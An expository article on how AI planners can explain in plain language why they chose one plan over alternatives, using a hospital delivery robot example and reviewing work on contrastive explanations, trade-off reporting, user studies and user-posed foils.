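# Short natural-language explanations of why an AI agent chose one plan over its alternatives

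## What it means to explain a plan by its rejected alternatives

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, meant to reach a goal. A *planner* is a program that searches for a plan using an explicit model of the available actions, their effects and their costs. Researchers have used planners to guide mobile robots and to route current through electricity networks. Usually several plans would reach the goal, and the people affected may want to know why the program chose one over the others. An explanation in ordinary language can name the main alternatives and the factors that decided between them. Making such an explanation both short and true is much harder than just writing one.

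### What a planner works out

In the textbook account, a state describes the world at one moment, such as the robot being at the pharmacy with an empty tray. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, effects, which change the state, and a cost, which may be time, money or something else. Given an initial state and a goal, the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. In the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, Nau (2025) calls any such sequence a solution, and calls a solution optimal if no other solution has a lower cost. Nau also warns that the model is unlikely to match the real environment perfectly. A gripper may slip, for example, or someone may lock a door. The resulting plan is therefore best according to the model, and a mistake in the model will carry over into any explanation drawn from it.

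When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence of actions may not be enough, so the planner instead computes a policy, a kind of plan that assigns an action to every state the robot might be in.

The single word "cost" often covers several things at once. An *objective* is one thing the plan is scored on, such as time, risk or intrusion, and a *weight* is how much one unit of an objective counts in the total. The most common way of combining them is a weighted sum:

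total cost = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses this form for a robot that must reach its destination quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on people's space. Every weight is positive, and each score is an expected value over the trip's possible outcomes.

The example used throughout is invented but close to theirs. A hospital robot has to carry medicine to a ward and has three possible routes. It scores each route on minutes, expected collisions, and the number of private areas it would cross, with weights of 1, 20 and 3 respectively. The planner looks for the route with the lowest total.

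| Route | Minutes (weight 1) | Expected collisions (weight 20) | Private areas (weight 3) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.1 | 1 | 12 + 2 + 3 = 17 |
| B | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 + 10 + 6 = 23 |
| C | 18 | 0.1 | 0 | 18 + 2 + 0 = 20 |

The robot takes A. An expected 0.5 collisions means one collision every two trips on average. Whoever configured the robot chose a weight of 20, which means it will take up to twenty extra minutes to avoid one collision. If the weight were less than 5, the robot would take B.

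None of the three routes is best at everything. B is the fastest, C crosses no private area, and A is faster than C and safer than B. Each is a *non-dominated* (or Pareto-optimal) plan, meaning that no other plan is better on one objective without being worse on another. Choosing among such plans always involves a *trade-off*, accepting a worse value on one objective to get a better value on another. A would dominate a fourth route that had the same collisions and private areas but took 13 minutes, and the only reason to reject that route would be that it is slower. A rejected plan needs a fuller explanation when it is better than the chosen plan on some objective.

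### Describing the plan, retracing the search, defending the choice

Suppose a nurse stops the robot and asks about its route. The robot might describe the plan, which is to go along the east corridor, past radiology and up in the lift. It might report how many partial routes the program examined and in what order. Or it might explain why it chose that route over another. Each answer gives different information, and even a complete version of one can leave the nurse without the others.

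Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argue that helping people make sense of a plan is a different task from explaining why the planner made its decisions. They are also sceptical of explaining a decision by retracing the search. Many planners pick actions by minimising a heuristic distance, a rough estimate of how far the goal still is, which is of little use to a person with no background in planning. Translated into plain words, it becomes "because it got me closer to the goal", which the person asking already knew. On their account, someone who asks for an explanation wants information that the system must have and the questioner lacks.

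The right explanation depends on who is asking. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats accounts of the search as explanations for the engineers who write and debug planning algorithms. According to the survey, end users care more about explanations drawn from the model of the task, meaning the actions, costs and goals. These explanations don't depend on the algorithm, so anyone with the table above can check that A costs less than B, whichever search method produced A.

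A plan is harder to explain than a single decision such as labelling a photograph. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the 2026 AAAI conference, point out that identifying the inputs behind one action does not show how that action serves the long-term objective. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. This looked pointless at the time, but it prepared the network for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure it. Baier and colleagues add that the environment may also need explaining, since the agent's picture of the world can differ from the world itself. If the nurse doesn't know that trolleys fill the short corridor every morning, the arithmetic about A and B won't make sense to her.

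### Why this rather than that

Much of the research on explaining choices rests on a claim from philosophy that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates this with a famine in India. A peasant there blames the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for keeping too little food in reserve. These answers are compatible because the drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why there was one in India rather than in other countries. The event compared with the actual one is called the *foil*. For plans, the foil is the alternative in "why this plan rather than that one?", and a *contrastive explanation* gives the reasons for preferring the chosen plan to it.

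A good reason against one foil may therefore be useless against another. The danger of collisions explains why the robot took A rather than B, but not why it took A rather than C, because A and C have the same expected collisions. The robot took A rather than C because A saves six minutes. Lipton's argument about events in general rules out explaining A on its own merits and then adding that a robot can only take one route at a time. If that strategy worked, whatever explained an outcome against one incompatible foil would explain it against all of them. But a race at high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie and not why he beat Williams, who also runs well at altitude.

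The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a contrastive answer must cite a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there rather than to Oxford in 1979. His wish to be among friends does not, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass this test while explaining nothing. He instead requires an actual difference between the two cases, a cause present in one with nothing corresponding to it in the other.

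He also offers a reason why people use foils. Asking only why the robot took A amounts to asking what would have been different if it hadn't, and there are too many answers. The delivery might have been urgent, the short corridor might have been clear, or somebody might have set the weights differently. Asking why it took A rather than B narrows the question enough to answer it. Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke shows why this is useful in practice. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many of the things that make the car run at all, and removing one of those could kill the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

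Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when several differences separate the two cases, particularly when they work against each other. Choices between non-dominated plans always involve differences that do. Plan A takes five minutes longer than plan B, but it avoids 0.4 collisions and one private area. A planner with explicit weights can at least put these differences on one scale. It values the avoided collisions at 8, the avoided private area at 3 and the extra time at 5, so A's advantages outweigh its disadvantage by 11 to 5. The extra five minutes are as real a difference as the collisions, so the explanation should include them as a disadvantage of the chosen plan.

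Fox and colleagues apply the contrastive idea to planning. For short plans, they think "why did you do that?" most likely implies "I would have done something else". The answer should then show that the questioner's alternative is flawed, or at least that the chosen plan is no worse. But one plan may take longer and cost less money than another, and which is better depends on what time is worth. The answer therefore needs a metric as well as a foil, and the nurse may have stated neither. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish foils that the user spells out, foils that stay implicit, and partial foils, such as "why doesn't the route go through the atrium?", which covers every route through the atrium.

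Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all why-questions work this way. They hold that some questions ask about a plain fact and have no hidden foil. People ask these questions out of curiosity, and a proper answer follows an unbroken chain of causes. This seems right for some questions about plans. Someone puzzled by the transformer may have had no rival schedule in mind and only want to know what the early switch was for, and Fox and colleagues allow for that answer too. The contrastive reading is much more natural for the choice between whole plans, if only because the alternatives are available to name.

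### Choosing what to mention

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and he stresses that explanations are selective as well as contrastive. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. Psychologists use one story, a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car accident. Its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people asked to explain the accident cite only a handful.

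The foil, or rejected plan, narrows what an explanation has to cover. A contrastive answer can be much shorter than a full one because it leaves out whatever the two plans share. Plans A and B both begin at the pharmacy and use the same battery, so the explanation can omit both facts. Miller complains that most systems accept a contrastive question but then give two complete explanations side by side, leaving the listener to find the difference.

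People also select causes in other ways that may be less safe for an explainer to copy. They favour abnormal causes, so faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, though the explosion needed both. They also favour intentional actions over accidents, and causes over probabilities. These findings are about what listeners accept as an explanation. A planner's total doesn't depend on whether a factor is unusual, so an explainer that always picked the most striking factor would sometimes pick one that made no difference to the choice. Selecting factors by difference from the foil at least limits the explanation to those on which the two plans differ.

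### One sentence, and what would make it accurate

Suppose the robot tells the nurse, "I took the longer corridor because the short one risks collisions." This explanation is a *gist*, a term from fuzzy-trace theory (a psychological theory of memory and judgement) for the bottom-line meaning of information as opposed to its exact details. It contains no numbers or weights, only one rejected route, one reason for rejecting it, and, in the word "longer", the disadvantage of the chosen route.

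The explanation accounts well for the choice of A over B. B was a real option, and its expected collisions are five times A's. Collisions are also a *decisive factor*, one without which the choice between the two plans would have gone the other way, since B wins by 13 to 15 when they are left out of the totals. But the explanation doesn't account for the rejection of C at all. "Longer" is also ambiguous, because C is longer still. A patient who minds robots passing through private areas would never learn that a route avoiding them all existed and that the robot rejected it to save six minutes.

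The collisions may not be the real reason for the robot's choice. A *rationale* is the set of reasons an agent states for its choice, whether or not they are the real ones. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two properties of rationales. A rationale is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the choice, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If the robot's weights were reset so that collisions counted for nothing and each private area counted for 5.5, the totals would be 17.5 for A, 18 for B and 18 for C. The robot would take the same route and could give the nurse the same sentence. It would sound as sensible as before but would now be false as an account of the choice, and the nurse would have no way of telling from the corridor.

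Someone can check a planner's explanation against its table, but a *language-model agent*, a system in which a language model chooses the actions and usually also explains them, may have no such table. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Miller, by contrast, writes that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation could in some cases matter more than the true cause. But the true cause seems to matter more for a nurse deciding whether to overrule the robot.

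There are four main approaches to producing these explanations. The first compares the chosen plan with non-dominated alternatives and explains the planner's trade-offs between them. The second waits for the user to ask about a particular alternative, then tests it. The third follows the way people explain their own choices and gives only the gist, and the fourth has a language model write the explanation. The approaches differ on what an explanation may leave out, since the alternatives most relevant to the planner's decision may not be the ones the listener cares about. They also differ on whether the stated reason is the real one, which is easier to ensure when the explanation comes from the planner's own figures than when a language model composes it. Finally, they differ on whether explanations help users judge plans better or only make users more willing to accept them.

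## Reporting the trade-off that the planner made

A planner that adds up weighted scores has already calculated the figures that an explanation needs. Route A beat route B with a score of 17 against 23 (lower is better), and the whole difference comes from minutes, collisions or private areas. Computing the explanation from these figures avoids guessing at the planner's reasons, because they are in the cost function. Somebody still has to connect the figures to words that a nurse would use, and the program has to pick which rejected routes to compare with the chosen one.

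### Labels that let software compare plans

Myers (2002), in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, addressed how to describe a plan in words. Earlier programs had described a plan by its structure. One turned every element of the plan, however trivial, into text, and another kept only the actions with enough causal links leading into them. Myers objected that a plan's structure reflects how the program divides up a task, which may not be how the user would. Two plans can have almost identical structures and still differ in the one respect that matters to the user.

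Her remedy was a layer of labels, called a domain metatheory, that a designer writes once for a whole planning domain. Some labels mark the type of activity, so that satellite, ground and aircraft reconnaissance all count as reconnaissance. Others grade methods of doing the same job, such as moving supplies by air (fast and expensive) or by land (slow and cheap). Labels called roles show what each unit, vehicle or place is for, such as the assault force or the landing site.

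Myers tried the labels on nine plans for a military rescue, in which forces based in Riyadh free hostages from the town hall in Mogadishu. The domain has more than 100 tasks, and its labels cover 12 types of activity, 13 graded qualities and over 75 roles. As a nested list of tasks, one of the two medium-sized plans runs to about fifty lines, and its strategy is hard to spot. These are some of the differences that her software found between the two:

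| | medium-plan-a | medium-plan-b |
|---|---|---|
| Activity found only in this plan | Refuelling | Suppressing enemy air defences |
| Reconnaissance | Satellite | Ground team |
| Assault force | Orange units only | Orange and green units |
| Fatigue of the force | High | Medium |
| Integrity of the force | High | Medium |
| Durability | Medium | Low |

The colours stand for units with different skills. The software leaves out many small differences in low-level tasks, which Myers regards as unimportant.

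Applied to all nine plans, the same labels show that only medium-plan-a involves refuelling and only small-plan-b has a low risk of casualties among the rescuers. Myers also defines a distance between plans, from 0 to 1, that averages their differences in activities, graded qualities and roles. Two variants of the largest plan are 0.08 apart, the two medium plans 0.31, and the simplest and most elaborate plans 0.58. Someone short of time could use these distances to choose a few plans that differ substantially.

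Myers ran no study with users, so it is only her judgement that officers would understand the plans better. Her grades are also rough, and she calls them a "quick and dirty" stand-in for proper evaluation. The grade for a whole plan is the average of the grades for its parts, with low counting as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, so a plan with one very dangerous flight and one very safe one is graded medium.

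The bigger gap here is that her comparison doesn't explain a choice. High fatigue presumably counts against medium-plan-a and high integrity in its favour, but the labels don't show how much fatigue a given gain in integrity is worth. That is fine if an officer will weigh the two, but if the planner has already done so, an explanation has to include how it weighed them.

### Keeping the numbers attached to their meaning

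Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018) made a first attempt at reporting the planner's trade-off in *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*. Two years later, Sukkerd and colleagues worked out in full how to find the alternatives and tested the explanations on people.

To find the route with the lowest total score, a planner needs only one number for each move, say 4 points for going from the lift to the ward. That number can't explain the choice of route, because it doesn't show travel time and collisions separately. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore have the designer record the properties behind the score in the model. The designer labels each location as public, semi-private or private, and gives each move a distance and a measure of how densely obstacles fill the path. The model calculates intrusion from the type of area, travel time from the distance, and collisions from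 the obstacles. A small dictionary links each objective to the term that people in the building would use for it.

The program can then total each objective separately. If Q is the amount of an objective that one action is expected to add, and J is the expected total from a given state to the end of the trip, then

J(state) = Q(state, action) + Σ P(next state) × J(next state)

The sum runs over every state the action might lead to, and P is the probability of each. If route B has two cluttered stretches, with 0.3 expected collisions on one and 0.2 on the other, then at the start of the route J for collisions is 0.5. The planner still combines these totals into a single cost, but the explainer can read each one separately.

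Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of objective because a single form of words would not suit them all:

- **Counts of events**, such as collisions. The program gives an expected number, as in "the expected number of collisions is 0.8".
- **Standard measurements**, such as travel time. The program gives an amount in ordinary units.
- **Non-standard measurements**, such as intrusiveness, for which the designer has to invent a scale. The program doesn't give the total. It reports how often each degree occurs, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

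It makes sense to treat invented scales differently. Suppose the hospital assigned 1 point to entering a waiting room and 3 to entering a bedroom. "Four points of intrusion" could then mean entering four waiting rooms, or one waiting room and one bedroom, and patients would not regard these as equivalent.

### Searching for the alternatives

A building may offer thousands of possible routes, so the explainer needs a rule for choosing which to mention. For each objective, Sukkerd and colleagues' explainer searches for a non-dominated plan that does better on that objective than the chosen plan.

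The program finds an alternative by solving the planning problem again with a ceiling on one objective, a set margin below the chosen plan's value. The other objectives keep their weights, and the capped objective gets a small one. The new plan meets the ceiling while giving up as little as possible on the other objectives. If the capped objective is travel time, for example, the small weight keeps the search from returning a needlessly slow route that still meets the limit, which could happen with no weight at all.

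For the robot on route A, a limit of 11 minutes leads to route B, and a limit of zero private areas leads to route C. No route has fewer than 0.1 expected collisions, so the explanation for that objective is just that the plan is already as good as possible. A search that covers every objective can't leave out C, as the one-sentence answer about collisions could, and the explainer can't choose only the alternatives that make the plan look good.

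The size of the margin affects which alternative the nurse hears about. Suppose the hospital also has a route D, nearly the same as A, which takes 11.5 minutes with 0.13 expected collisions and crosses one private area. Its total is 17.1. If the margin is a few seconds, the search for a faster route returns D, and the nurse hears that the robot could have saved half a minute by accepting 0.03 more expected collisions. This is true, but she learns almost nothing from it about how the robot treats time and safety. With a margin of three minutes, D no longer qualifies, and she hears about B instead.

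A margin can also be too large. At six minutes, no route gets under the ceiling, so a strict search finds nothing, even though B would have been worth mentioning. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow an alternative to exceed the ceiling at a penalty, as long as it still improves on the chosen plan. The result depends on the size of the penalty. With a ceiling of 6 minutes, a penalty of 3 points for each minute over it gives B, and a penalty of 2 gives D. The paper leaves the choice of ceilings and penalties open, so the designer's settings would partly determine which rejected plan the user hears about, even though every figure in the explanation is correct.

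Sukkerd and colleagues also require each alternative to be deterministic, meaning that it always prescribes the same action in the same situation. The standard method for planning under a ceiling doesn't guarantee this. Given a limit of 10 minutes on average, it would have the robot take B on 40 per cent of trips and A on the rest, for an average of 0.26 collisions. That may be a good policy for a fleet making thousands of deliveries, but a robot making one delivery will take only one route, so an alternative that picks the route at random isn't much use to the nurse. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore add yes-or-no variables that force a single action in each state.

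### Filling in the template

The wording comes from a fixed template. The robot states what it could improve and by how much, shows the alternative on a map, states what would get worse and by how much, and ends by saying that the gain is not worth the loss. For route A against route B, it would come out roughly like this:

> I could shorten the trip by 5 minutes by taking the short corridor, but that would increase the expected number of collisions by 0.4 and take me through one more private area. I decided against it because the shorter trip is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion.

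A similar passage would follow for C, with six minutes lost and one private area avoided. Each figure is the difference between two rows of the table, and the robot could have taken either route.

"I decided not to do that" is slightly inaccurate, because the planner looked for the lowest total and may never have examined B as a complete route. The explainer found B afterwards by solving a different problem. But the rest of the explanation still holds, because it describes the model and not the search. B was available, it was faster and riskier, and it scored worse under the robot's weights. Someone deciding whether to overrule the robot would want to know those facts.

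The template could also be used for problems that don't involve corridors. In *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, a set of slides on the same project, Garlan (2021) suggests it for scheduling at an outpatient clinic, where patients' waiting times compete with revenue, overtime and idle time. He also suggests it for drones that have to find targets without being shot down.

### What happened when people used it

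Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant received invented preferences for a robot's package delivery, expressed as prices such as $1 per second of travel time. Participants saw a map of the robot's proposed route, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. They had to say whether it was the best available route at those prices and how confident they were in their answer.

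In half of the scenarios, the robot's route was the best one. In the other half, the robot had planned with randomly drawn weights that didn't match the participant's prices, and a better route existed. Participants didn't know which kind of scenario they had. Each person answered three of 48 questions, which covered three scenarios for each of 16 sets of prices.

The control group saw only the map and the figures for the proposed route. The treatment group also saw the contrastive explanations, with one to three alternatives. As a check, all participants had to calculate the total cost of the robot's route, with a calculator if they wanted, and answer one easy extra question. Seven people failed, leaving 49 in the control group and 50 in the treatment group, who gave 297 answers in total.

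The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also words this as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which overstates it, because odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Putting the paper's regression coefficients back into percentages, for a typical participant and question, gives the following:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
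|---|---|---|
| Robot's route is the best for the participant | 68% correct | 89% correct |
| A better route exists | 44% correct | 75% correct |

When the robot's weights did not match their preferences, people without explanations scored slightly below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Garlan attributes this to a tendency to agree with the robot, and calls it potential overtrust.

Confidence rose as well, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.74. Because higher confidence is harmful without higher accuracy, the two were combined in a score from −4 to +4, which is positive for confidence in right answers and negative for confidence in wrong ones. The explanations added 1.72 points. For people without explanations whose robot had the wrong weights, the coefficients give a score of about −0.2, which means they placed slightly more confidence in wrong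 answers than in right ones. They were also no less confident than people whose robot had the right weights.

This is a good result, and the task is well chosen in one respect. It has a right answer, which is often to disagree with the robot, so an explanation that merely made people trust the robot would have lowered accuracy in half the scenarios.

It's less clear which part of the explanation helped participants. The treatment group received the figures for up to three other routes, while the control group had to find other routes on the map. With a price list and a calculator, a participant given those figures could work out the cost of each alternative and answer "no" whenever one was cheaper. The statement that the gain was "not worth" the loss may have contributed nothing. A third group given only a table of the alternatives would have settled this, but the study didn't include one.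 Even so, the result supports choosing the alternatives from the planner's objectives.

The task is also a proxy for understanding, as the authors acknowledge. It measures whether people can tell that a plan fits preferences they have been given. Real users rarely know what they would give up to avoid 0.4 of a collision, and the study didn't test whether participants could predict the robot's choice on a new map. A few alternatives also don't prove that a plan is the best one. The search looks for one improved plan per objective and still applies the robot's weights to the other objectives, so a user with very different priorities might prefer a route that the search never returns.

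### Not worth it to whom

A sceptical nurse could object that the template gives her no reason at all. The robot rejects the shorter trip because it counts each extra collision as 20 minutes, but that figure is just a number somebody typed in. The last sentence of the template restates the weights as a verdict without justifying them.

No explanation computed from the weights can justify them, but it can show a nurse that they differ from her own. Plan C would have taken six minutes longer and kept the robot out of a private area, and it differed from the chosen plan in no other objective. Since the robot rejected C, its cost function must penalise entering one private area less than a six-minute delay, whatever the other weights are. A nurse who would gladly wait six minutes to spare a patient the intrusion can then tell that the robot is planning with the wrong priorities. The misaligned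 scenarios in the user study tested almost exactly this, and there the explanations raised accuracy from about 44 to 75 per cent.

The comparison with B reveals less, because the robot gave up five minutes to avoid both 0.4 collisions and one private area, and the passage doesn't show which of the two mattered. The template would produce exactly the same text if collisions counted for almost nothing and each private area counted for 5.5, so it has the same weakness as the one-sentence answer.

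So explanations computed from the planner's own figures can be unfaithful, but they are easy to repair. Sukkerd and colleagues already include a way to show the user how much each objective contributes to the chosen plan's total. Doing the same for the rejected plan, B, would show that collisions account for 10 of its 23 points with the original weights and almost none of its 18 with the altered ones. The program could also drop each objective in turn and report which ones decide the choice between A and B. With the original weights, only collisions do. The planner has the information for such a report, though how far the report can be trimmed is a separate question.

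A user who finds the weights wrong will want to change them, but this is hard without knowing how new weights would affect the plan. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (2023) describes people who set preferences for such systems without being aware of the trade-offs between qualities. Its approach generates many plans under different weights and uses machine learning to find patterns in them. In Garlan's slides, the robot's plans fall into groups with names such as "the balanced", "the fast" and "the intrusiveness-avoidant". A user can choose among these named groups more easily than between safety weights of 0.3 and 0.4.

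In *What Impact do my Preferences Have?*, Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson (2024) let the user set the weights from the start. Their tool, OBJUST, reuses map data from the software that Sukkerd's group at Carnegie Mellon University released. The user moves sliders to compare the objectives in pairs, and the screen shows the best route, some alternatives with their costs, and a written explanation. In their worked example, one path is shorter and less intrusive and the other is safer. With half the weight on safety and a quarter each on time and privacy, the safer path is best, with a cost of 1.29 against 1.5, which few people would have guessed from the sliders. The seven people who evaluated the tool generally found that the explanations helped them see the effect of their preferences, but a group that small can show little more than that the idea is workable.

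Both tools assume that the user has stated the right goal and limits. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) drops that assumption. It studies planning agents that offer trade-offs outside the user's original request, such as a trip that breaks one stated condition but compensates in another way. In its user study, participants read a short profile of a traveller and make six choices between a plan that fits the original request and one that doesn't. In three of the choices, the plan outside the request offers something the traveller values. The other three are decoys, in which that plan makes the same sacrifice for something the traveller doesn't value. Decoys would also be useful in studies of robot explanations, because they identify participants who accept any trade-off that sounds reasonable.

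### Who writes the labels

The methods so far all require someone to name the objectives and tie them to the model. Myers concedes that designing the labels well "remains a bit of an art", and her rescue domain needed around a hundred. Sukkerd's method also requires the designer to write the planning problem in a special form.

For a planner with weighted objectives, much of the work needed for explanations is already done. The hospital robot's builders had to write formulas for collisions and private areas, or the planner couldn't have taken them into account. The explainer needs those formulas kept separate and a dictionary of terms. It also helps that the labels and the cost function refer to the same thing. Myers's grades are separate from any cost that a planner minimises, so a plan could get a good grade for speed for reasons that had no part in its selection.

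Designers can reduce the work by settling for labels that suit nearly every domain. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, compare plans on cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and generate a text from the differences. A designer can add another quality, such as the risk of injury, by copying the same structure. The three generic qualities would explain why the robot chose A over C, which is slower, but not why it chose A over B, unless the hospital had already included collisions in "cost". Even then, the nurse would hear that B had a higher cost without learning why.

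Software may eventually write more of the planning model. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025) combines a language model with logic programming to produce planning models for robots, including one for an arm that builds structures from blocks. The generated models support more than one objective. The arm often repeated the same combinations of blocks when it planned for the highest probability of finishing, and built more varied sets when it planned for reward. A contrastive explanation could use this difference. Somebody would still have to check that a generated label such as "intrusive" matches what the people in the building mean by it.

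### Policies learned from experience

Trade-offs are hardest to report when the robot has no explicit cost model. In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. If the designers combined time, safety and privacy into one reward, the trained policy maps situations to actions and contains no separate figure for collisions that an explainer could read off.

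Part of the method still works for a learned policy. Engineers can run the policy in a simulator, count the minutes and collisions, do the same for an alternative policy and report the differences. Those figures would be sound, but they could not support the template's final clause, "because the shorter trip is not worth the extra collisions". Without a record of how the reward was put together, that clause would be a guess about why training produced this policy.

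Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the rewards separate. Sukkerd and colleagues mention earlier work that splits a learning agent's reward into meaningful types and compares individual actions on each type, though not whole plans. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective, and two papers from 2026 try to explain the resulting trade-offs. *TREX* (Rajapakse, 2026) groups segments of the agent's behaviour, trains new policies with one group left out, and measures how much their rewards and actions differ from those of the original policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) estimates how much individual recorded runs influenced what the agent learned under different weights on the objectives. It also distinguishes cases where the objectives conflict from cases where they align. When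 they align, one policy is best under any weights, so there is no trade-off to explain.

Both methods trace a trade-off back to behaviour or training data, which should help an engineer who wants to change that trade-off. But the nurse asked what would have been worse about taking the other corridor. To answer her, the learning system would still need a second policy for comparison and a name for each reward.

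## Answering with the alternative the user has in mind

A nurse who asks why the robot didn't take a certain route has already picked the alternative. An explainer that searches for its own alternatives may never find hers. Suppose she always walks to the ward by the 13-minute route that A dominates. A list of non-dominated plans would omit that route, so she would hear about B and C instead of the route she asked about.

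Lipton's point that each foil needs its own reason supports letting the user choose the foil, since usually only she knows which one she has in mind. Her choice may also show that she cares about something missing from the cost function, or that her route is better. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) argues that planners can't be expected to produce optimal plans for problems involving times and real numbers, so an expert's suggestion may improve the plan.

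On the fuller version of this view, the answer should give the cause of the difference between the two plans as well as its size. "Your route takes a minute longer" is correct, but the nurse can do little with it. If the robot adds that its map shows a lift as broken, she can point out that someone repaired it on Tuesday.

### From a question to a second plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, treat the user's question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. For the hospital robot, their method would go like this:

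1. The nurse asks, "Why did you take A rather than the short corridor?"
2. The program turns her foil into a constraint: the plan must use the short corridor.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model, which gives a hypothetical model.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model and returns B, the cheapest plan that uses the short corridor.
5. The program shows A and B side by side, with total costs of 17 and 23.

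The planner stays the same. The program forces an action into the plan by giving that action an extra effect, a marker recording that the robot has done it, and adding the marker to the goal. No plan can reach the goal without the action. The program confines an action to a certain period by adding a precondition that holds only during that period. Before showing the new plan, the program also checks it against the original model, so the user can be sure the alternative would work in the original problem too.

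Their running example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, but Jerry doesn't deliver the pallet for that shelf until the end. A user might ask why Tom doesn't wait at least another eight minutes. With that wait required, the planner has Tom prepare the shelf at minute 17. Tom is then still blocking the shelf when Jerry needs to reach it, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan.

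If the second plan is better than the first, Krarup and colleagues think the explanation should acknowledge this and show which differences produced the improvement. If the objectives compete, it's possible that neither plan is better, and the explanation can then only report how each difference affects the score. When the planner finds no plan, their program reports the failure without giving a reason.

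The user can then add another constraint, or go back and try a different one. Someone who thinks a pallet took "too long" to arrive can tighten the constraints a little at a time, without deciding at the start how long is too long. The process ends when the user accepts a plan or decides that further questions are pointless, perhaps because their own plan is better than any the planner has produced.

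The comparison in step 5 is the weak point. The program colours the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled, and the user can compare the costs, but the user has to work out how the changed actions affect the costs and why the two plans had to differ.

### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions such a program should handle, Krarup and colleagues showed animated videos of three plans to 15 people with no background in planning. The videos showed a family crossing a river by boat, six packages being delivered by trucks and aeroplanes, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them, and 157 of the 168 were why-questions. For the second and third videos, they were told to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, but they could ask anything about the first, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were still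 why-questions.

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action missing from the plan? | 17 |
| Why do these two actions come in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now, rather than a certain time earlier or later? | 6 |
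| Why doesn't this action happen within a certain period? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues count the first seven types, 90 per cent of all the questions, as contrastive. Half of these are of the largest type, "Why is this action in the plan?" The only alternative this question implies is leaving the action out, and someone who just wanted to know what the action was for might ask it in the same words. The other six types, which make up 45 per cent of all the questions, name a particular missing action, replacement, order or time. The method can still handle questions about why an action is in the plan, because the program can forbid the action and show what happens without it.

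### Why the second plan costs more

Suppose a delivery firm's planner sends a parcel by truck 1 and the user asks why it didn't send truck 2. A second plan that uses truck 2 has a longer route, but showing this to the user doesn't explain why truck 2 can't take the shorter one. The explanation is that the shorter route crosses a bridge with a weight limit, and truck 2 is too heavy.

*Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds such causes automatically. It removes a detail from both the original problem and the one with the user's constraint, then solves both again. If the two plans are now equally good, the removed detail was a cause of the difference. Without the weight limit, truck 2 also crosses the bridge and the difference disappears. If the program instead removed the rule that somebody must sign for the parcel, truck 2 would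 still have to go the long way round.

They call such a removal an *abstraction*, a change that keeps every existing plan valid and may allow new ones. The program can delete a property from the whole model or only from actions' preconditions. It can also let an action take any length of time, or let a scheduled event happen at any moment. It tries single removals first and then combinations.

In the main example, a driver has to deliver meat to one place and cereals to another. A refrigerated truck can drop off the cereals first and finish in 25 minutes. The user wants to use an unrefrigerated truck, in which the meat would spoil after 22 minutes. That truck has to deliver the meat first, and both deliveries then take 35 minutes. If the meat never spoiled, either truck could finish in 25 minutes.

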